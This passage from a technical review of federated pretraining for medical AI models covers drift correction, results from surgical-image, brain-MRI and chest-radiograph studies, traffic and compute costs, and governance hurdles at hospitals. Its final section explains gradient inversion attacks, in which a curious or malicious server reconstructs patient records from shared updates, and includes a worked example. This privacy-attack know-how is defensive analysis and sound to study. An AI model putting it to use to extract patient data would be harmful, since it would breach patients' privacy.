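Partly personal models keep some parameters private to each hospital and share the rest. In the example, a personal w would be 0 at hospital A and 10 at hospital B, and neither would lose anything. But the hospitals would learn nothing from each other about w, and a new hospital would have to train its own value. Burkhart and colleagues suggest using such models, and further pretraining at each hospital, to get more from other hospitals' records.

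Other methods change only what the server does with the returned models. FedNova, for example, scales each hospital's update according to how many steps the hospital took, so that hospitals that train longer do not dominate. *OvA-LP* (2025) argues that changes at the server cannot fully remove drift, because drift starts inside the hospitals, whose gradients point in different directions and fluctuate from batch to batch. The results in *Protocol Choices* fit this view. Tuned FedAdam scored 0.810 on the 49 hospitals and 0.876 on the care units, close to FedAvg both times. This also suggests that FedAdam may have failed in the pretraining study on intensive care records because of poor settings rather than the method itself.

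### Surgical images, where plain averaging failed

In *Federated EndoViT*, Kirchner, Jenke and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 734,549 images from nine public collections of surgical videos, treating each collection as one hospital in a simulated federation. The collections cover different operations, some done by keyhole surgery and some with robots, and range in size from 761 to 350,539 images.

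The model divides each image into 256 patches, hides three-quarters of them and learns to reconstruct the hidden ones. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated hospital trained for one pass through its own images. Kirchner and colleagues then counted how many of the 256 patches the model reconstructed with an error below each of four limits.

| Pretraining method | Error below 0.3 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.01 |
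|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 171 | 126 | 92 | 45 |
| FedSAM | 168 | 112 | 82 | 39 |
| FedAvg | 67 | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| FedAdam | 67 | 24 | 11 | 0 |
| Krum | 65 | 23 | 10 | 0 |

FedSAM nearly matched pooled training at the loosest limit and reached about 87% to 89% of pooled training's count at the three stricter limits. Kirchner and colleagues used an adaptive version of FedSAM. They also averaged successive versions of the shared model in the final rounds, but this averaging made little difference to reconstruction.

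They then fine-tuned the FedSAM model and the pooled model in the same way and compared them on new tasks, including outlining organs and instruments in gallbladder operations. The table shows the average overlap with the correct outlines, measured as the shared area divided by the total area that the two outlines cover.

| Labelled videos for fine-tuning | High resolution, pooled | High resolution, federated | Low resolution, pooled | Low resolution, federated |
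|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 42.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 45.5% | 60.3% | 61.1% | 59.0% |
| All | 67.8% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.4% |

The pooled model outperformed the federated model in all four low-resolution comparisons, and at high resolution with all the labels. The federated model was far ahead at high resolution with few labels. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that averaging produces general features but smooths out fine detail, which only sharp images can restore. However, the federated model did about equally well at both resolutions. With one, two or four labelled videos, the pooled model scored 15.6 to 19.5 points lower at high resolution than at low resolution, but with all the videos it scored no lower. The federated model's lead may therefore reflect a problem in fine-tuning the pooled model on few labels.

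Another task was to recognise which instrument is doing what to which tissue. With all the labelled videos, the federated model's mean average precision was 40.8%, compared with 31.3% for the pooled model. With two, four or eight videos, the models scored within 1.3 points of each other. The pooled model's 31.3% is suspicious because it scored higher, 33.2%, with only eight videos. Its score was also the same to two decimal places whether Kirchner and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model or only its output layer. Either fine-tuning the rest of the model made no difference or one result appears twice by mistake.

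The federated and pooled models were about equally good at recognising the phase of an operation, with final accuracies of 89.0% and 88.4%. On videos of gynaecological operations, the federated model detected bleeding more accurately (82.5% against 78.1%), and the two were within half a point of each other on smoke and surgical actions. An ordinary convolutional network, ResNet50, beat both models at detecting bleeding (92.1%) and recognising actions (76.1%, against 69.1% for each of them). Three of the nine pretraining collections also contain gynaecological operations, although Kirchner and colleagues present these videos as a test on a new kind of surgery.

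Training only the output layer tests pretraining more directly because the pretrained features stay fixed. In this test, the pooled model beat the FedSAM model on every task, by 1.3 to 2.1 points in outlining, 4.4 points in recognising instruments and actions, and 4.6 to 6.5 points in phase-recognition accuracy. Pretraining with FedSAM therefore came close to pooling but did not equal it, and fine-tuning the whole model hid much of the difference.

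### Did plain averaging get a fair test?

Kirchner and colleagues conclude that FedSAM is critical for pretraining on such varied images, but their comparison shows only that FedAvg failed with one set of training settings. They kept the number of rounds, batch size and local learning rate the same for every method and tuned only method-specific settings, such as FedAdam's decay constants. Plain FedAvg has no such settings, so they did not tune it.

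A learning rate that suits one method or federation may not suit another. In *Protocol Choices*, SCAFFOLD's best local learning rate was 100 times larger for the 49 hospitals than for the care units. Tuning the default settings raised SCAFFOLD's ROC-AUC on the hospitals by 0.023, nearly four times its final lead over FedAvg.

The failures in the surgical study were also very similar, even though FedAvg, FedAdam and Krum combine the hospitals' models in different ways. Standard Krum keeps the one model closest to the others instead of averaging, so if averaging had spoiled otherwise good models, Krum should have given a different result. The matching scores suggest that local training itself may have stalled, perhaps at the point where the model fills each hidden patch with a rough average colour. FedSAM's different steps may have carried training past that point, whether or not the minima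 it found were flatter. Running FedAvg with several learning rates would test this. Fine-tuning the FedAvg model on the surgical tasks would also help, because Kirchner and colleagues compared it with the others only on reconstruction.

### Why plain averaging worked on brain scans and records

In the brain MRI study by Yu and colleagues, the server averaged the model copies 150 times, once after every 200 local steps. In the surgical study it averaged them only 15 times, each time after every copy had made a full pass through its own collection, so the copy trained on the largest collection took about 460 times as many steps per round as the one trained on the smallest. Longer local training can let the copies drift further apart. Brain scans are probably also more alike than surgical images, since each scan shows a whole head, while the surgical collections show different organs, instruments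 and camera positions.

The intensive care records came from only three health systems, which had already agreed on a common format and a shared list of tokens. Local training totaled one pass through the data, so with a single round, each hospital trained alone for the whole pass and the server averaged the three models once, at the end. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.767 with one round, 0.779 with five, and 0.781 with 10 or 50. The good result from a single late average suggests that the three models had not drifted far apart. Still, the hospitals' own models did slightly better on average, so federated averaging did little harm but did not improve average performance.

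In *Protocol Choices*, data were spread less evenly across care units than across the 49 hospitals. The emergency department held 79% of the hospital stays, and death rates ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% across units. FedAvg reached its best validation score after about seven rounds on average and then got steadily worse, so keeping the model from the 50th round instead of the best one lowered ROC-AUC by 0.084. Among the 49 hospitals, the largest held only 5.5% of the stays, death rates ranged from 5.3% to 17.5%, and FedAvg kept improving until nearly the end. Keeping the best round's model instead of the last can therefore limit the harm from drift.

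### How far do federated models fall behind pooled ones?

*Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared six federated methods on five public medical datasets that combine two to four kinds of data, such as X-rays and written reports. It simulated federations of three or five hospitals, some with a similar mix of cases at every hospital and others with a mix that differed between hospitals. The table compares pooled training with the best federated result for each dataset, with all scores out of 100.

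| Task | Pooled | Best federated | Federated shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours (Dice) | 84.9 | 84.1 | 0.8 |
| Findings on chest X-rays (ROC-AUC) | 92.4 | 84.8 | 7.6 |
| Matching X-rays to heart tracings and blood tests (accuracy) | 41.4 | 38.1 | 3.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about pathology images (F1) | 87.1 | 87.9 | −0.7 |
| Questions about records and X-rays (F1) | 52.4 | 51.6 | 0.8 |

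Chhetri and colleagues describe the shortfall as typically less than 1 to 1.5%, except on the chest X-rays, where it is nearly 7%. The matching task is also outside that range. The comparison favours federation, because each federated score is the highest of between 18 and 42 results from different methods and ways of dividing the data. Chhetri and colleagues could divide only the tumour scans by the centres that supplied them. With that more realistic division, the best method scored 82.4, 2.5 points behind pooling.

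Differences between hospitals do not seem to explain the large gap on chest X-rays. With three hospitals, FedAvg scored 83.0 when each had a similar mix of findings, 83.8 when the mixes differed moderately and 84.1 when they differed most. The gap therefore existed even when the mixes were similar. Something else in the federated training, such as its schedule or learning rate, probably caused most of it.

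No repair was best in every setting. FedProx had the highest score in 7 of the 16 settings with differing data, and FedAvg did in 3, but many margins were small and each score is an average of only three runs.

The matching task is closest to pretraining, because the model learns without diagnostic labels which X-ray, heart tracing and blood tests belong to the same patient. Some of the repairs scored far below FedAvg on this task. With three similar hospitals, FedAvg scored 38.1, SCAFFOLD 26.9 and FedNova 11.9. SCAFFOLD's score fell to 11.6 when the hospitals differed most. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that frequent gradient corrections made the training unstable. They ran SCAFFOLD with Adam, so the problem that *Protocol Choices* identified may also have contributed.

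### Masked or contrastive pretraining?

The matching task uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar descriptions to things that belong together and, in most versions, different descriptions to things that do not. For images, the things that belong together are usually two altered copies of the same picture, for example with different cropping or colours. The brain MRI and surgical studies instead used masked pretraining, in which the model fills in hidden parts of an image.

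Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Robustness of Distributed Self-Supervised Learning Frameworks Against Non-IID Data*, give a theorem that masked pretraining is less sensitive than contrastive learning to differences between participants' data. They describe the data as points in d dimensions, with a few main directions that separate the classes, and measure how much of each main direction the learned features capture, from 0 for none to 1 for all. They define a method's sensitivity as the difference between its best-captured and worst-captured main directions. According to the theorem, this difference is larger for contrastive learning than for masked pretraining as d grows without limit.

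This is because contrastive learning compares two altered images, and the alterations add randomness that also depends on which classes a participant holds. Masking splits an image into two parts that both keep some of the original data. Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much of a main direction a single participant's model can miss. With d dimensions, the limit shrinks in proportion to d^(−3/5) for contrastive learning and d^(−4/5) for masked pretraining. At 100,000 dimensions, roughly the size of a small colour image, the limit would be ten times as large for contrastive learning if the constants in the two formulas were equal.

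The assumptions are far from a federation of hospitals:

- The model is linear, so it has none of the layered structure of a real network, and the formula for masked pretraining is a simplified one that compares the hidden and visible parts.
- Every participant has the same amount of data, nearly all of it from two classes that are common nowhere else.
- The number of participants grows only as the twentieth root of d, so doubling it requires data with about a million times as many dimensions.

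The theorem also covers differences in which classes participants hold. It does not cover differences in scanners or in how often staff order tests.

Chen and colleagues' experiments on everyday photographs support the direction of the result. In one comparison, differing data lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 5.5 points after contrastive pretraining and by 0.4 points after masked pretraining. With a convolutional network, the losses were 1.1 and 0.7 points, but the contrastive model was still slightly more accurate than the masked one (57.8% against 57.2%), so the method less sensitive to differing data does not always produce the better model.

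Clinical evidence is limited. In *Med-MMFL*, FedAvg's score on the contrastive matching task fell from 38.1 to about 33 when the three hospitals' data differed, while its scores on most other tasks barely changed. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, pretrained without federation on health records from three hospital systems and tested at a fourth, none of which they name. ROC-AUC was 0.812 with masked pretraining, 0.806 with contrastive pretraining and 0.819 with no pretraining. The surgical study also shows that masked pretraining can fail badly under plain averaging, at least with unsuitable settings.

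### Starting from pretrained weights

Hospitals can also start federated training from a model pretrained elsewhere. With a good starting point, each copy should have less to learn and so drift less. Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis*, using a simulated federation of five collections with 407,648 chest radiographs in total. One collection came from children with a median age of two, and the other four from adults. The task was to recognise pneumonia and radiographs with no abnormality.

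The study compared training a separate model on each collection, training one federated model across all five, and training a federated model across all five starting from the weights of DINOv2, which Meta had pretrained without labels on 142 million general images. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for the two labels.

| Collection (training images) | Trained alone | Federated | Federated from DINOv2 |
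|---|---|---|---|
| Children, Vietnam (7,728) | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.786 |
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam (15,000) | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.944 |
| ChestX-ray14, United States (86,524) | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| PadChest, Spain (88,480) | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| CheXpert, United States (128,356) | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.803 |

Ordinary federation lowered accuracy for the two largest collections, PadChest and CheXpert, significantly so for CheXpert. Starting from DINOv2 reversed the loss for PadChest and recovered more than half of it for CheXpert, where training only on its own data still did slightly better. For the children's radiographs, the gain from ordinary federation could have been chance. Starting from DINOv2 made the gain significant, though all of it came from pneumonia. Across the five collections, the DINOv2 start raised accuracy by 0.004 to 0.013 over ordinary federation.

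These gains would probably have been larger against a model trained from scratch, because the ordinary federated model already started from weights pretrained on labelled photographs. The server gave all five collections equal weight in the average, so the 7,728 children's images counted as much as the 128,356 from CheXpert. That may be one reason accuracy fell on the largest collections.

The models trained on a single collection did not start from DINOv2, so the last column combines the effects of federation and better starting weights. CheXpert's hospital might have gained more by downloading DINOv2 and training on its own images than by joining the federation. The missing comparison, training on each collection alone from DINOv2, would show how much of the improvement came from federation.

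## What does it cost to run the training across real hospitals?

Transferring the model between hospitals is one of the smaller costs of federated pretraining. For the brain scan and intensive care models, one hospital's share of the traffic would take between eight minutes and three hours on an ordinary connection. Computing costs more, and many hospitals do not own suitable machines. The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Staff must convert records to a shared format, negotiate contracts, open firewalls and repair failed runs, and most of that work is not needed in simulated federations.

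### How much data the hospitals would send

In every round, a hospital downloads the shared model and uploads its own trained copy. Its total traffic is

parameters × bytes per parameter × 2 × rounds

BrainFedFM has 102.35 million parameters during pretraining, which take up 409 MB at the usual 4 bytes each. A hospital would send and receive a total of 819 MB per round, or 123 GB over the 150 rounds that Yu and colleagues ran. At 100 megabits (12.5 MB) per second, the transfer would take 2.7 hours, spread over the whole run. The table adds the intensive care model of Burkhart and colleagues and a hypothetical language model with 7 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each.

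| Model | Parameters | Rounds | Traffic per hospital | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care records | 76.9 million | 10 | 6.2 GB | 8 minutes |
| BrainFedFM | 102.35 million | 150 | 123 GB | 2.7 hours |
| Language model | 7 billion | 150 | 4,200 GB | 3.9 days |

The server handles every hospital's traffic. With 42 hospitals, BrainFedFM's server would move 5.2 TB, which would take about 11.5 hours at 1 gigabit per second.

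Federation would take more than twice the traffic of sending every scan once to a central store. On the standard 1 mm grid, a brain scan has about 7.2 million voxels and takes up about 14 MB at 2 bytes per voxel, so all 164,707 scans would come to about 2.4 TB. The smallest site, with 70 scans, holds about 1 GB of images but would exchange 123 GB of parameters.

Researchers used to worry more about network traffic. Rehman, Pinaya and colleagues (2023), in *Federated learning for medical imaging radiology*, cited a warning that models sending 30 to 150 MB per round could clog wireless or very large networks. BrainFedFM is larger than that, but a hospital with a wired connection of 100 megabits per second would spend just over a minute of each round on transfer. Some methods for correcting client drift send more data. SCAFFOLD, for example, roughly doubles the traffic because it also exchanges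 gradient estimates as large as the model itself.

### How many rounds does pretraining need?

Traffic is proportional to the number of rounds, so the simplest way to reduce it is to average the models less often. Burkhart and colleagues varied the number of FedAvg rounds while keeping the total training at one pass through the data. The table shows the accuracy of their models alongside the traffic.

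| Rounds | Traffic per hospital | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 GB | 0.767 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 3.1 GB | 0.779 | 0.308 |
| 10 | 6.2 GB | 0.781 | 0.308 |
| 50 | 30.8 GB | 0.781 | 0.307 |

Five training rounds gave nearly all the benefit. The best number of rounds was 10 at the University of Chicago, 5 at Northwestern and 50 at Beth Israel Deaconess, but with 5 or more rounds, no hospital's score varied by more than 0.009, which is within the margin of error.

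The result may not hold for federations with more hospitals or less similar data. Plain averaging failed in the surgical image study, which used only 15 rounds, but the study's training settings may have caused the failure.

Real federations have used very different training schedules. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained a model to outline lung damage on CT scans at six German university hospitals and averaged 1,000 times, once every 250 batches. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (2025), a study of heart CT scans at eight German university hospitals, used 20 rounds, with ten passes through the local data in each. For a 100 MB model, each hospital would transfer 200 GB over 1,000 rounds or 4 GB over 20 rounds, counting both uploads and downloads.

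### Sending less in each round

Compression reduces the size of each message. Storing each parameter in 2 bytes instead of 4 halves the traffic but introduces some rounding error. A hospital can also send only some of the parameters. Rehman and colleagues describe a study of brain scans in which each site shared just 10% of the model, mainly to expose less about its patients.

If a hospital uploads only the tenth of BrainFedFM's parameters that changed most, its upload shrinks from 409 MB to 54 MB, a factor of 7.6 rather than 10. The values take up 41 MB, and a list marking which parameters they are takes up another 13 MB, at one bit per parameter. The download hardly shrinks if the hospitals pick different parameters. With 42 hospitals choosing independently, almost 99% of the parameters would change in every round.

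For large language models, adapters save far more. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small correction to its tables of parameters. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has 16.8 million entries. LoRA represents its correction as the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have 131,072 entries. The hospitals train and send only the narrow tables.

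The study adapted a model of 8 billion parameters in two rounds at two simulated sites. Sending only the adapters moved a total of 1.25 GB, 99.48% less than the 239 GB that sending the full model would have moved. Training took 6.9 compute hours and about 14 GB of memory, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. A model with 1 billion parameters needed 1.8 hours and about 2 GB, but was about 3% less accurate at finding medical terms in notes and up to 7% less accurate at identifying how they were related.

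Adapters work because the frozen model has already been trained. Hospitals that pretrain from scratch start with random parameters, which are not worth freezing, so they have to send the whole model. They could instead use adapters to continue pretraining an existing language model on their clinical notes. For pretraining itself, the same study cites DiLoCo, a method that cuts traffic by averaging only rarely among loosely connected computing clusters. The method does not address privacy or the differences between hospitals' data.

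In swarm learning, the hospitals combine their models without a central server. If each of 42 hospitals sent its copy of BrainFedFM to every other one, each would transfer about 5 TB over the run, as much as a central server would have handled.

### The computing bill

Yu and colleagues pretrained BrainFedFM on four Nvidia H800 data centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each. The run took 26.3 days, or 2,525 GPU-hours. Every site took the same number of training steps, so it is reasonable to divide the total evenly, which gives about 60 GPU-hours per site. That is 24 minutes of computing per round, more than 20 times as long as the transfer.

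If all 42 hospitals had one such chip and worked at the same time, the run would take less than three days. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* (2026) lists this sharing of computation as an advantage of federated learning. But every hospital then needs a suitable machine, whereas a pooled project needs only one computing centre. A hospital that only adapts the finished model needs much less computing power. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BrainFedFM on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory.

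The 2,525 GPU-hours covered one pretraining run. Each full trial of another learning rate or masking rule would take as many again, and federated results can depend heavily on these settings. Tuning is also slower across institutions because every trial occupies every hospital's machine.

The hospital that holds the data usually pays for the computing, even when researchers elsewhere start the job. Boutros warns that outside users could accidentally or deliberately run up large cloud bills for the host. Hospitals can limit use, or agree to repay each other or let each other use their machines in return.

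### Slow and absent hospitals

In the usual design, the server waits for every hospital before it averages, so one slow machine delays everyone. If one of BrainFedFM's 42 hospitals had a GPU a quarter as fast as the others, its share of each round would take 96 minutes instead of 24. The other 41 machines would be idle for 72 minutes each round, and the whole run would take about ten days.

Unequal data also leave machines idle when hospitals train on all their records. In the intensive care federation, Beth Israel Deaconess's machine would sit idle for more than half of every round while an identical machine at Northwestern worked through more records. BrainFedFM avoids this by giving every site the same number of training steps, as the German lung study did, but faster machines still have to wait for slower ones.

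Hospitals also drop out of training rounds. If each of 42 hospitals is available for 99% of rounds, and their failures are independent, all 42 will be available in only 66% of rounds. About 50 of BrainFedFM's 150 rounds would have to wait for a missing hospital or go ahead without it. Going ahead saves time, but the shared model learns more from hospitals with reliable machines. Yu and colleagues simulated every site taking part in every round, and they acknowledge that they did not test absent or slow sites.

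In the German lung study, runs failed frequently at first. Bujotzek and colleagues traced some of the failures to routine maintenance, such as nightly backups of the hospitals' virtual machines. Mismatched GPU drivers and hospitals that went offline also stopped runs. The team began saving the model regularly so that a failed run could resume from the last saved copy. Before each restart, the researchers and the hospital's IT staff had to check that the site was ready again.

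### Converting the data

Nobody can convert a federation's records to the common format centrally. Each hospital has to map its own codes when it joins, and again whenever its computer system changes. The mapping still needs clinical experts, because automatic methods remain complex and can do much worse, as Burkhart and colleagues note.

Hospitals must normally also agree on the whole training pipeline, including which variables to use and how to prepare them. *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, by Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, describes a system meant to loosen this requirement. Hospitals share a common data standard called OMOP, but each chooses its own variables and model design. The researchers tested the system on a divided public dataset and on synthetic patients, and deployment at real hospitals is still under way. The approach suits predictions such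 as readmission within 30 days better than pretraining, where the hospitals have to build one model together.

Images need less translation than records, but they still need preparation. For the lung study, each hospital first computed a summary of its scans, which the server merged and sent back so that every site would set up the same model. The experts' outlines caused more trouble because the instructions for drawing them were not detailed enough. Three hospitals drew the outlines by hand, and the other three corrected outlines that software had drawn first. Bujotzek and colleagues blame these differences for some of the model's poor performance, and recommend a detailed data specification and a shared glossary before data collection starts.

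Boutros considers cleaning, formatting and checking data often the slowest part of a real project. Pretraining avoids the cost of outlining and labelling, but it uses far more records, and more kinds of them, so mapping them to a common format takes longer.

### Firewalls and software versions

Federated training requires a hospital to run an outside program that can access patient data, use the hospital's machines and exchange files with another institution. Hospital networks are built to keep such programs out, and Boutros notes that many hospitals can allow them only by making exceptions to their security rules. Security staff then have to review the risk, decide which network ports to open and monitor the traffic for as long as the federation runs. Discussions with security staff can take longer than any other preparation, so Boutros advises starting them first.

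The usual compromise is for the hospital to open the connection. In the heart CT study, the eight hospitals could open connections only from inside their own networks, to a server behind a firewall at Heidelberg University. The server accepted connections only from listed network addresses and required a username and password.

Some hospitals in the German lung network restricted internet access so tightly that their staff could not download the software. Bujotzek and colleagues found that the most effective solution was a complete virtual machine that hospitals could install offline. Updates remained difficult because each urgent fix required a joint session with every site's IT staff, and all sites had to run compatible versions. The researchers suggest distributing the finished model either in one additional round or by email as a compressed file.

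Changes are riskier during a long pretraining run, because a new version of the software or data can alter the result without anyone noticing. Boutros recommends freezing the versions of both before a large run and recording them with the model.

### Debugging data that nobody else may see

A researcher can open the record that caused a pooled training run to fail, but in a federated run they usually have no right to see such a record, and the people who do may not know how the model works.

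Bujotzek and colleagues could detect some bad data only through worse results at one hospital. They had to rely on local staff to find the cause, often in long video calls between the software engineers and the hospital's IT department. They rate these calls as their least effective solution and would have preferred remote access to the hospital's server.

Automatic checks at each site can catch many problems earlier. In the lung study, they confirmed that each scan matched its outline, had the expected dimensions and contained the right number of labels. The researchers also counted the separate pieces in each outline and found many more at the three hospitals that had started from software-drawn outlines. This revealed the difference in methods without anyone having to inspect another hospital's images.

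Boutros suggests rehearsing at two sites on public or synthetic data that everyone can see in full. The data should contain deliberate faults, such as missing values at only one site. Simple models should come before large ones, because they run quickly and make it easier to tell a data fault from a training fault.

Pretraining makes some faults harder to notice. If one hospital records potassium in the wrong unit, a model that predicts the next token can learn the wrong pattern as easily as the right one, and there are no outcome labels to expose the mistake. Comparing how often each token occurs at each hospital would test for this with little effort.

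### Approvals, contracts and ownership

Each institution normally needs its own ethics approval. In *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (2025), a federated study of deep learning, every participating institution obtained approval and sent a copy to the lead partner, a Dutch radiotherapy clinic. The clinic received its own approval in November 2020, more than four years before the study appeared. Recruiting partners was one of the study's four main stages. Simulations need approvals too. Burkhart and colleagues had them from two institutions and used the Boston records under a data use agreement.

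Hospitals need contracts as well as approvals. The German lung network signed a separate contract with each hospital and also needed agreements that let the software's engineers work on the hospitals' systems. If 42 hospitals each signed with one central coordinator, they would need 42 contracts, compared with 861 if every pair signed its own. The lung network's partners also had to settle in their contracts whether a trained model counts as patient data, and they agreed to treat it as if it did not.

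Boutros recommends a written federation agreement that covers:

- who is legally responsible for the data
- who may use the code and the model
- how to report a breach
- how a new hospital joins
- what happens when a patient or a hospital withdraws.

When a hospital withdraws, its patients' data has already influenced the shared model. The agreement therefore has to specify whether the remaining hospitals may keep using the model and whether the departing hospital may keep a copy.

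Disputes over control and model ownership can delay a project before it begins. Rehman and colleagues describe this risk for federations with a central server, and cite BrainTorrent, in which hospitals exchange models directly, partly as a way around such disputes. This removes the question of who runs the server, but the hospitals still have to decide who may sell or publish the result.

These questions are probably harder for a pretrained model than for a single-purpose tool, such as one that outlines lung damage. A hospital deciding whether to help train a general model on its patients' records cannot foresee everything that others might do with the model.

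If Santos and Keane are right that real federations are rare mostly because of governance and infrastructure, better averaging methods will do little to make such federations more common.

### Accounts from running networks

Few published studies train across real, separate sites. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, found that 6 of 68 studies (8.8%) did. It also lists 32 that divided their data by source institution and 34 that split the data artificially, with some studies in more than one group. The two broader healthcare reviews from 2024 found similar shares of studies that trained across real sites.

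The Cancer AI Alliance, a working network of four American cancer centres, has $40 million in funding and seven technology partners, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK). Dana-Farber, a member, puts the centres' combined data at more than 1 million patients. The alliance spent a year building its infrastructure before it began testing the platform on eight research projects (Fred Hutch, 2026). It plans to support dozens of models on the same platform, so the $40 million covers more than these eight projects. The high initial cost favours a standing network over a federation that exists to train one model.

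The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has moved in smaller steps. After a pilot with two other institutions, it spent 2025 testing network connections with three cancer centres, according to NCI's *federated learning* (2026). In 2026 it is funding four centres to combine LoRA adapters that each has trained on its own data. This takes less communication and computing than pretraining a model from scratch.

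Canada's network puts most of its effort into access. In *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (2026), the Digital Health & Discovery Platform describes a central hub connected to a computer inside each hospital. The hub receives only descriptions of the data, such as table names, record counts and date ranges, so researchers can see what exists. The platform is still under development and does not replace hospital approvals, so a researcher in Vancouver who wants to use records in Montreal and Toronto must get approval from each hospital separately. In October 2026, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany announced joint AI development across hospitals in a press release titled *Föderiertes Lernen*.

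The six surgical centres in *Decentralized, privacy-preserving surgical video analysis with Swarm Learning* (2025) named hardware failure and poor links to electronic patient records as the main obstacles to using the system in practice. The study used 397 videos of appendix operations from these centres, which are in several countries. Six centres are a small sample, but both problems would also affect pretraining. Hardware is more likely to fail during a run that lasts for days, and pretraining a model on health records requires a working link to them.

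## What can be reconstructed about patients from the shared updates?

An attacker who sees a hospital's update can sometimes reconstruct the records or images that produced it, which is called gradient inversion. If the hospital took one training step on one patient, the reconstruction can be exact. Reconstruction gets harder with every extra patient in a step and every extra step before the hospital shares its update. Federated pretraining takes hundreds of steps between updates, which probably protects most patients from a server that only looks at the updates. Nobody seems to have published an attack on federated pretraining, though, so this is an inference from smaller models. A server that also tampers with the model is more dangerous.

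### Why an update contains patient data

The simplest case is a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input value. A neuron with three inputs computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

where the x values describe the patient, the w values are the neuron's weights and b is its bias. Training works out how much the model's error would change if z rose slightly. This number is the error signal, e. Raising w₁ slightly raises z by x₁ times as much, and raising b raises z by the same amount. The gradients are therefore e·x₁, e·x₂ and e·x₃ for the weights, and e for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient leaves the patient's values.

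Suppose a patient has the values (2, 0, 1) and the error signal is 0.5. The weight gradients are (1, 0, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the patient's record, (2, 0, 1).

If the batch also contains a second patient, with the values (0, 3, 1) and an error signal of −0.2, that patient's weight gradients are (0, −0.6, −0.2). The hospital's gradients are the sums over both patients, (1, −0.6, 0.3) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (3.3, −2, 1), which matches neither patient. It is 1.67 times the first record minus 0.67 times the second, and only the last value is right, because both patients share it. Two training steps on one patient each would mix the records in much the same way, since the hospital sends only the total change.

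However, mixing does not always protect patients. In many networks, a neuron switches off for any patient whose z is negative, and that patient then adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If a neuron is on for only one patient in a large batch, division still returns that patient's exact record. Each neuron also mixes the patients in different proportions, so an attacker has several equations for the same unknowns. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that separate batches of up to 200 examples this way. These attacks require the batch to have fewer examples than each example has input values, which is common for images but rare for tables of patient data.

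### What a record model can reveal about rare events

Models of health records start with a lookup table instead of a fully connected layer. In the intensive care model of Burkhart and colleagues, the table has one row of 1,024 numbers for each of its 1,344 tokens. A row that the model never looks up has no effect on the predictions, so its gradient is zero. If the model uses this table only for input, a server can compare the table before and after training to see which events occurred at the hospital. A changed row for a rare drug or diagnosis would show that at least one patient there had it.

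Extra training steps don't hide which events a hospital's patients had, because a row that the hospital has never used gets no gradient at any step. Training on more patients does make an update less revealing. The University of Chicago trained on about 1,540 stays in each of ten rounds, so a changed row would show that at least one of those patients had the event, but not which one. A small hospital's update could narrow down who had the event much further, especially if the attacker already knew who had been admitted.

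This signal can be weaker when a model uses one table both to look up events and to score possible next events, as many do, because scoring gives every row a gradient. Burkhart and colleagues do not state whether their model shares a table, but it probably does. They report 76.9 million parameters, which matches one shared table if the rest of the model follows the smallest Llama 3.2 model. Two tables would give 78.3 million.

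A shared table can still leak information. Suppose the model gives three possible next events probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third one happens. The error signals for their scores are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, so only the event that occurred has a negative signal. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that use gradients to find which labels are in a hospital's data, and sometimes how many of each. In record pretraining, the label at each position is the next event in the patient's stay. How well these attacks would work on a model of hospital events is unknown.

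### The curious server and the malicious server

Studies of gradient inversion usually assume one of two attackers. An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the updates. A malicious server changes the model it sends out so that the hospitals' updates reveal more. Someone who breaks into the server could do the same, even if its operator is honest.

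In both cases, the attacker sees each hospital's update separately. In some forms of swarm learning, every member of the federation can see the others' updates. Secure aggregation is meant to hide individual updates by revealing only their sum to the server.

### Three families of attack

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides reconstruction attacks into optimisation, generative and analytic methods, and tests examples of each on everyday photographs and pictures of faces.

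In an optimisation attack, the attacker starts with random noise in place of the patient's image, calculates the update that the noise would have produced, and adjusts the image until its update resembles the hospital's. This requires little besides the model and the update, so a curious server operator can do it. The attack did worse with larger batches, higher resolution, more complex networks and better-trained models. It also did worse when images in a batch had the same label. With four small images in a batch, the reconstructions had a structural similarity to the originals (1 for identical images) of 0.74 when all the labels differed and 0.41 when they were all the same.

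Guo and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, the limit on the reconstruction error contains a term that grows with the square root of the number of values in the batch. That term would be about 37 times as large for one of BrainFedFM's brain scan cubes, which has 4.1 million voxels, as for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Real attacks don't meet the proof's conditions, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

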